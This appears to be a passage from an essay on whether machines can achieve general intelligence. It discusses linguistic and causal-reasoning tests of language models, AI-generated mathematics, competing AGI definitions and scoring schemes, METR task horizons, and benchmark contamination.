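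| Altered English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order for every sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed scrambled order for each length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Verb ending four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Reversed after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The Llama model even predicted fully reversed English very slightly better than the control. These results favour Chomsky's description of large models, but the larger models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They may have learned reversed English as a transformation of the English they had already learned. The study therefore doesn't show how easily they would learn it as a first language, and it can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its earlier training.

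People may not fit the theory perfectly either. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and invented rules that depended on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Brain scans differed between the two kinds of rule, though, which Chomsky's supporters take as evidence that people learn them by different means.

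The studies matter a great deal for whether language models can serve as theories of the human mind, but much less for whether general-purpose AI is possible, because a system that learned French and backwards French equally well would still know French.

### Sentences about dogs and glarts

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* that models pick up statistical patterns in text without learning how phrases combine, and that more computing power won't easily fix this. They tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and ran each prompt three times.

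The model correctly handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which means that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. But when the researchers replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", and added one word too many, it wrongly called the result grammatical. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which doesn't compare the number of athletes with anything. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it gave "Who did who see?", which English speakers can use to ask about both people at once.

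In a further test it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. One of these was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet.

People make some of these errors too. They often accept the sentence about Beijing until they try to say what it means. The model also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas found that people rated sentences missing a verb in this way as no worse than complete ones. Since fluent speakers make these errors, they can't prove that a machine lacks a speaker's knowledge of grammar.

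Judging a sentence is also a different skill from using one. A child can speak grammatically for years without being able to explain a rule. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer a glart question. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended and included a caveat that the answer might change if "glart" took its subject and object in a different order from "please". This suggests that at least one failure was specific to a particular model rather than inherent in the whole approach, though a single prompt doesn't show that newer models have mastered syntax.

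Chomsky and his co-authors also predicted that such programs might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Current chatbots readily interpret it correctly.

### The Wright brothers and the data

Felin and Holweg argue that people have an advantage over AI because they reason with causal theories. In their view, AI predicts from past data and is largely imitative, whereas people can believe something that the available data don't support and then act to produce new data. They call this mismatch a "data-belief asymmetry", and their main example is powered flight.

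The example is a good one. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin said he had no faith in any form of flight except ballooning. Wilbur and Orville Wright persisted, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the wing's area, V the speed of the air, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant that engineers had long taken to be 0.005. The brothers built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings and concluded that k was nearer 0.0033, which by itself cuts the predicted lift by a third. They flew in December 1903. A system that merely repeated the prevailing opinion of 1901 would have told them to give up.

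However, the Wright brothers had some evidence for their belief, since birds fly and Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s. Many other inventors have believed in something against the evidence and been wrong, including those who tried to build perpetual motion machines. The valuable skill is choosing which unlikely ideas to test, and a system that predicts from data can do that. Suppose an experiment costs £1,000 and success would be worth £1 million. A forecaster who put the chance of success at only 1% should still recommend the experiment, because the expected return is £10,000.

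AlphaGo learned from human games, but it has also departed from what people do. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 games. It had also trained by playing against itself and could look ahead, and it rated the move highly. Felin and Holweg could repeat Fjelland's point that Go has fixed rules, and add that the Wrights had to work out what to measure. These differences made flight harder, but they don't explain why a machine with access to a wind tunnel couldn't work out what to measure too.

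Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest against a system that only imitates text, and much weaker against systems that also learn from the results of their own actions.

### Explanatory guesses

The computer scientist Erik Larson makes a related argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. If you know that a leaking pipe wets the floor and that the pipe is leaking, you can deduce that the floor is wet. If the floor has been wet every morning this week, you can infer by induction that it will be wet tomorrow. If you find the floor wet and guess that a pipe is leaking, you are using abduction, which means inferring an explanation.

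Abduction can lead to a false conclusion, since the dog may have knocked over its bowl. Larson argues that it pervades ordinary thought, that it doesn't reduce to deduction or induction, and that nobody knows how to program it. He predicts that present methods will not lead to general intelligence. His argument rests on the current state of knowledge, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible for machines in principle.

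Programs can rank explanations. By Bayes's rule, the probability of an explanation A given an observation C is proportional to P(C | A) × P(A). Suppose there is a 1% chance that the pipe leaked overnight and a 90% chance that a leak would wet the floor, giving 0.009. If there is a 5% chance that the dog knocked over its bowl and a 60% chance that this would wet the floor, the product is 0.03. The dog is therefore more than three times as likely as the leak to be the cause. But Larson's objection is mainly about where the two explanations came from, which the rule doesn't cover.

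In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a laboratory robot that both generated explanations and tested them. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but not which genes were responsible. Adam looked up genes that do the same job in other species, searched the yeast genome for similar ones, and grew strains of yeast to test its guesses. The researchers confirmed some of its conclusions by hand.

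Larson can object that people had decided in advance what form Adam's guesses would take, since each one linked a gene to an enzyme. Language models don't have this restriction. A model asked why a kitchen floor is wet may suggest a defrosting freezer or condensation, even though nobody has given it a list of possible causes. These guesses may come from patterns in text, as do many of the guesses made by a person who has read a plumbing manual. The claim that machines can't form explanatory guesses at all is no longer plausible. Experiments are needed to find out how often they form good ones in unfamiliar areas.

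### What tests of causal reasoning have found

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, and that machines that only learn associations can't do this. A 1986 British study of kidney stone treatments shows the difference between associations and the effects of interventions.

| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
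| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery looks better overall, but open surgery did better for both sizes of stone. Doctors had mostly used open surgery on the large stones, which are harder to treat. To estimate what would happen if every patient had treatment T, Pearl's method averages over the sizes z in the proportions found among all patients:

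P(success | do(T)) = Σ P(success | T, z) × P(z).

About 51% of the stones were small, so the estimate is 83% for open surgery and 78% for keyhole surgery, the reverse of the overall figures.

A computer can easily do this sum, but it needs to know that the size of a stone affects both the choice of treatment and the result. Neither a computer nor a doctor could learn that from the table alone. People learn about causes from experiments, other people and background knowledge, all of which can also be available to a machine. Guerzhoy classes Pearl's objection as a claim about what models can learn, because Pearl gives no reason to think that a neural network couldn't represent causes.

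Early tests of causal reasoning in language models gave mixed results. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 97% accurate at identifying which of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. It may have memorized some of the answers, because the test was public. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues removed real-world clues by describing correlations among variables with names like A, B and C, and asking which causal conclusions followed. The 17 models did little better than chance. Further training helped, but the gains largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

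Those models are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra mostly needed fewer actions than the human baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also test causal reasoning because players have to find out what their key presses do. The games are far simpler than medicine, but they require reasoning about interventions, which Pearl thought was beyond machines that only learn associations.

A system can also learn something about experimenting from text alone. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that a system trained only to imitate another's experiments could later run its own, on causal structures absent from its training data. People also learn this way when they read how somebody else ran an experiment.

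### New mathematics and a disputed enzyme

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her claim is false if it means that a computer can't produce a result its programmers didn't know.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. A second program scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, and anyone can check it. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, but they didn't supply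 the method.

Claims that AI has solved open problems need more care. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but not invention.

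In January 2026, amateurs using GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system obtained a proof of problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously after some feedback on a first attempt. He noted that earlier papers contained similar results with similar methods.

Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check is very reliable for the proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the theorem is the one people meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which have no negatives. A careless translation can turn a hard question into an easy one, so a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

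On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so these remain claims of discovery until mathematicians have read them. People still need to judge whether the formally checked results are new and whether they matter.

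Laboratory science is harder to assess. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If so, we can't tell how much of the discovery was Claude's without a record of what the researchers gave it and what it added. The case is weak evidence for machine invention. The mathematical results are much stronger evidence, because anyone can check a proof without trusting the company that published it.

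### Two ways to catch a fish

The linguist Philip Resnik warned that language models may tell us little about how people process language. He compared the two to sharks and dolphins, since a shark can find its prey by electric fields while a dolphin uses echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks. For general-purpose AI to be possible, machines need only achieve the same results as people, even if they do so by different means.

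A system that learns language differently from people may also have different limits. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little written text, so a learner that needed trillions of words in each language would never master them. But models can apply what they have learned from other languages. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

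Invention by search is limited because it works best when a computer can score each attempt. AlphaEvolve could test a method of multiplication in moments, but a chemist may need weeks to find out whether a proposed enzyme works. Robots like Adam can do some of that testing, though they have to wait for yeast to grow, as human scientists do.

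## How much of human cognition machines now cover

A new proof or a good translation shows that a machine has one ability. To estimate how much of human cognition machines cover, researchers must list abilities, test a machine on each and decide how to combine the results. Their choices at each step can change the estimate.

### Ten domains

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. Psychologists developed the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the theory and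 notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones.

That leaves ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The table gives a typical task for each domain and the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
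| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
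| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly multiply 9 × 10 × 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It also got none of the four points for not making up facts. The scores are dated, since in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

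### How the weights change the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory specifies the domains, but whoever applies it must choose the weights and the rule for combining scores.

If an employer who cares mainly about knowledge, writing and mathematics gave each of them 25% of the weight and split the last 25% equally among the other seven domains, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 82.5%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, and the other half to reasoning about quantities, new problems, images and language. Based on the nearest scores in the table, GPT-5 would average 77.5% on those four. If it scored zero on sensing and movement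 because it has no body, its total would be about 39%.

An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, penalises such imbalance by using a family of averages. For domain scores s₁ to s_n, the average is

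M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest domains count for more. At p = 0, the formula's limit takes its place. This is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. In the earlier set of scores that Fourati used, GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%, its geometric mean was 16%, and its average at p = −1 was 0%. Fourati's own measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, gave 24%.

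The 16% depends heavily on what Fourati substituted for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he used a tiny positive number instead. If he had used 1%, the geometric mean would have been about 39%.

A simpler rule is to require a minimum score in every domain. If the minimum were 50%, GPT-5 would pass in five domains and fail in five. But strict minimums would also exclude some people. Someone born deaf would fail auditory processing. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test (the average is 100). He needed care for the rest of his life, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' point that amnesia is a severe handicap, but it would still be odd to deny that he had general intelligence.

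### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI based on how a machine's performance compares with people's. An "emerging" system is roughly as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, classing AlphaGo as a virtuoso at one game and ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. A general system has to perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to get that rating, so it can still qualify if it does badly in one domain.

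*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists ten faculties to measure, which overlap with Hendrycks and colleagues' domains but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition. It proposes giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to machines and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the machine beats on each faculty.

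One of the hypothetical machines scores above the human median on all ten faculties. Most people would probably not meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. The true share would be higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

The paper does not profile any real system, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create such tests.

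The two groups also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a poor memory. A model that keeps a notebook might therefore score well on memory under one approach and badly under the other.

### Newer comparisons with people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 language models with 12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 high-school students on questions about themselves, other people and their situation. The best model scored 66.8 out of 100, while the engineers averaged 66.7, the doctoral students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. With so few people in each group, the gap between the best model and the engineers is too small to be meaningful. The median model scored 57.9, and most models were clearly weaker than people at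 metacognition and self-awareness. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the kinds of mistakes models make by giving text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 freely downloadable models, none of them among the most capable systems of 2026. The Stroop test involves naming the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, while the models' fell from 93% to 56%. The models' confidence was also a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, people were more confident in the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the models and the 50% expected from guessing.

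The models did better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75% against 33%) but worse at repeating three digits backwards (61% against 96%). The digits stayed visible to the models throughout, so the tasks didn't test their memory capacity. The results still show that when a model matches a person's score on one task, we can't reliably predict that it will do so on another.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, try to make such failures predictable. They rate how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, on a scale from 0 to 5, and estimate the level at which a system starts to fail. They compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts at unknown heights. The results for the six AI systems they profiled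 differed more between capabilities than between model families, so rival companies' models apparently tend to be good and bad at the same things.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that leading models did well on simple text versions of clinical tests but struggled with image versions and harder tasks. Its human comparison group had only 11 participants.

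### Learning on the job

A new employee gradually learns which clients are difficult and why the last attempt at a project failed. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it has to get such information from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Some models can handle a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through that much in about ten days.

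A model can save notes and read them later, and GPT-6 Astra's notes helped it play the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a note helps only if the model records the right thing and looks it up at the right time. Skills gained through practice are also hard to put into notes.

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on its own experience. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network trained on new material can abruptly lose what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experience. Nobody has yet shown that this would give a model a memory as dependable as a person's. But the difficulty arises with known training methods, and nobody has proved that other methods would share it.

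### How long a task can be

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. If h were four hours and β were 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks but only 9% of forty-hour ones.

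METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, GPT-5's horizon was roughly 50 to 60 times GPT-4's, whereas its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale was only about twice as high. By May 2026, METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the method can no longer measure the strongest models well.

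A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace somebody for two working days, because most of the tasks involve software and have results that a program can check, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with the projects they were working on. In one comparison, outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as its maintainers did. A task that counts as four hours might therefore take a regular employee less than an hour.

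Research is a harder test because nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tackled research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are very few, researchers who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to satisfy, and newer models have come out since. But the test suggests that being able to carry out experiments doesn't guarantee research that specialists would accept, and METR's horizon doesn't measure whether they would.

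### Benchmarks that mislead

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because many of the tests are faulty or have leaked into the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from GitHub. A solution counts as correct if it passes the software project's own tests. Companies usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best models scored around 80%.

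In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected programs that worked. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while tests that reject working programs lower it. If the tests for all 82 flawed problems rejected every solution that wasn't memorised, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models had failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show how inaccurate they were.

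Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to limit leaks of test problems into training data. When it was released, leading models scored about 23%, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the gap.

Multiple-choice exams have similar problems. In one study that Landgrebe and Smith describe, researchers hid a wrong answer from a question and asked models to guess it. Some commercial models guessed correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the question. Public rankings based on users' votes can also mislead, because some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good but chance typically moves a score by 10 points either way, the highest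 score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a test stops measuring an ability once companies optimise for the test, an example of Goodhart's law. But they concede that this doesn't support their claim that AGI is impossible. That claim covers every possible machine, and a machine may have an ability that a faulty test can't establish.

### Problems with no answers to memorise

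Leaks can't explain success on a problem that nobody had written down before the model was trained. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each year and keeps them secret until the contest. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of them, enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded Google's solutions. The private ARC-AGI-3 games and the recent proofs of open mathematical problems are further examples.

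New olympiad problems can still resemble old ones, because they draw on a fairly small stock of techniques. A model may have learned these techniques from thousands of past questions, as human contestants do. These results therefore rule out memorised answers but don't show how well the models would handle a new kind of problem. They do count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on tests whose material is constantly renewed.

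### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*). They start from the fact that we judge a stranger's intelligence by what she says and does, without inspecting her brain, and don't expect her to be perfect, to know every subject or to think exactly as we do. They say that, by the same standard, language models have shown human-level intelligence through their record in conversation, exams, mathematics and programming. In a 2025 experiment, for example, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

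Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied that good performance on such tasks can come from statistical approximation and is not the same as general intelligence. This is a fair warning against inferring too much from exams. A person who passes a medical exam can usually also remember a patient from last week, so the exam is evidence of abilities it doesn't test. That inference is unsafe for a machine whose abilities are uneven. But if "statistical approximation" only describes how the models work, the objection is about process, and a system that handled unfamiliar tasks as well as people do would still have the ability.

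The two sides also use different standards. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which requires competence in all ten domains and scored GPT-5 at 57%. Chen and colleagues ask for sufficient breadth and depth but allow gaps. Majumdar would object to both standards because "human-level" has no fixed meaning when people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. The same dispute returned in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" about GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

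Chen and colleagues make a good case that machines are now competent across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including many that nobody built them for. Their case is weaker if AGI has to match people at nearly everything, since that would include learning a job over several months.

### What a score can refute

A claim that a barrier exists in principle covers every machine of some kind, so a single machine that gets past the barrier refutes the claim. If a critic had said that no program could ever solve an unseen olympiad problem, the 2025 results would have refuted that. The success has to be genuine, which is why leaked problems matter, and it has to involve the ability the critic had in mind. Searle's argument allows for perfect answers, so no exam result could refute it.

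A low score is much weaker evidence, because it describes one machine at one time. GPT-4 scored zero in four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains: reasoning, vision, hearing and long-term memory storage. GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later, scored above zero in the first three. It still scored zero in memory storage, but a critic who calls that a permanent limit would have to explain why no machine could ever learn from experience and retain what it had learned.
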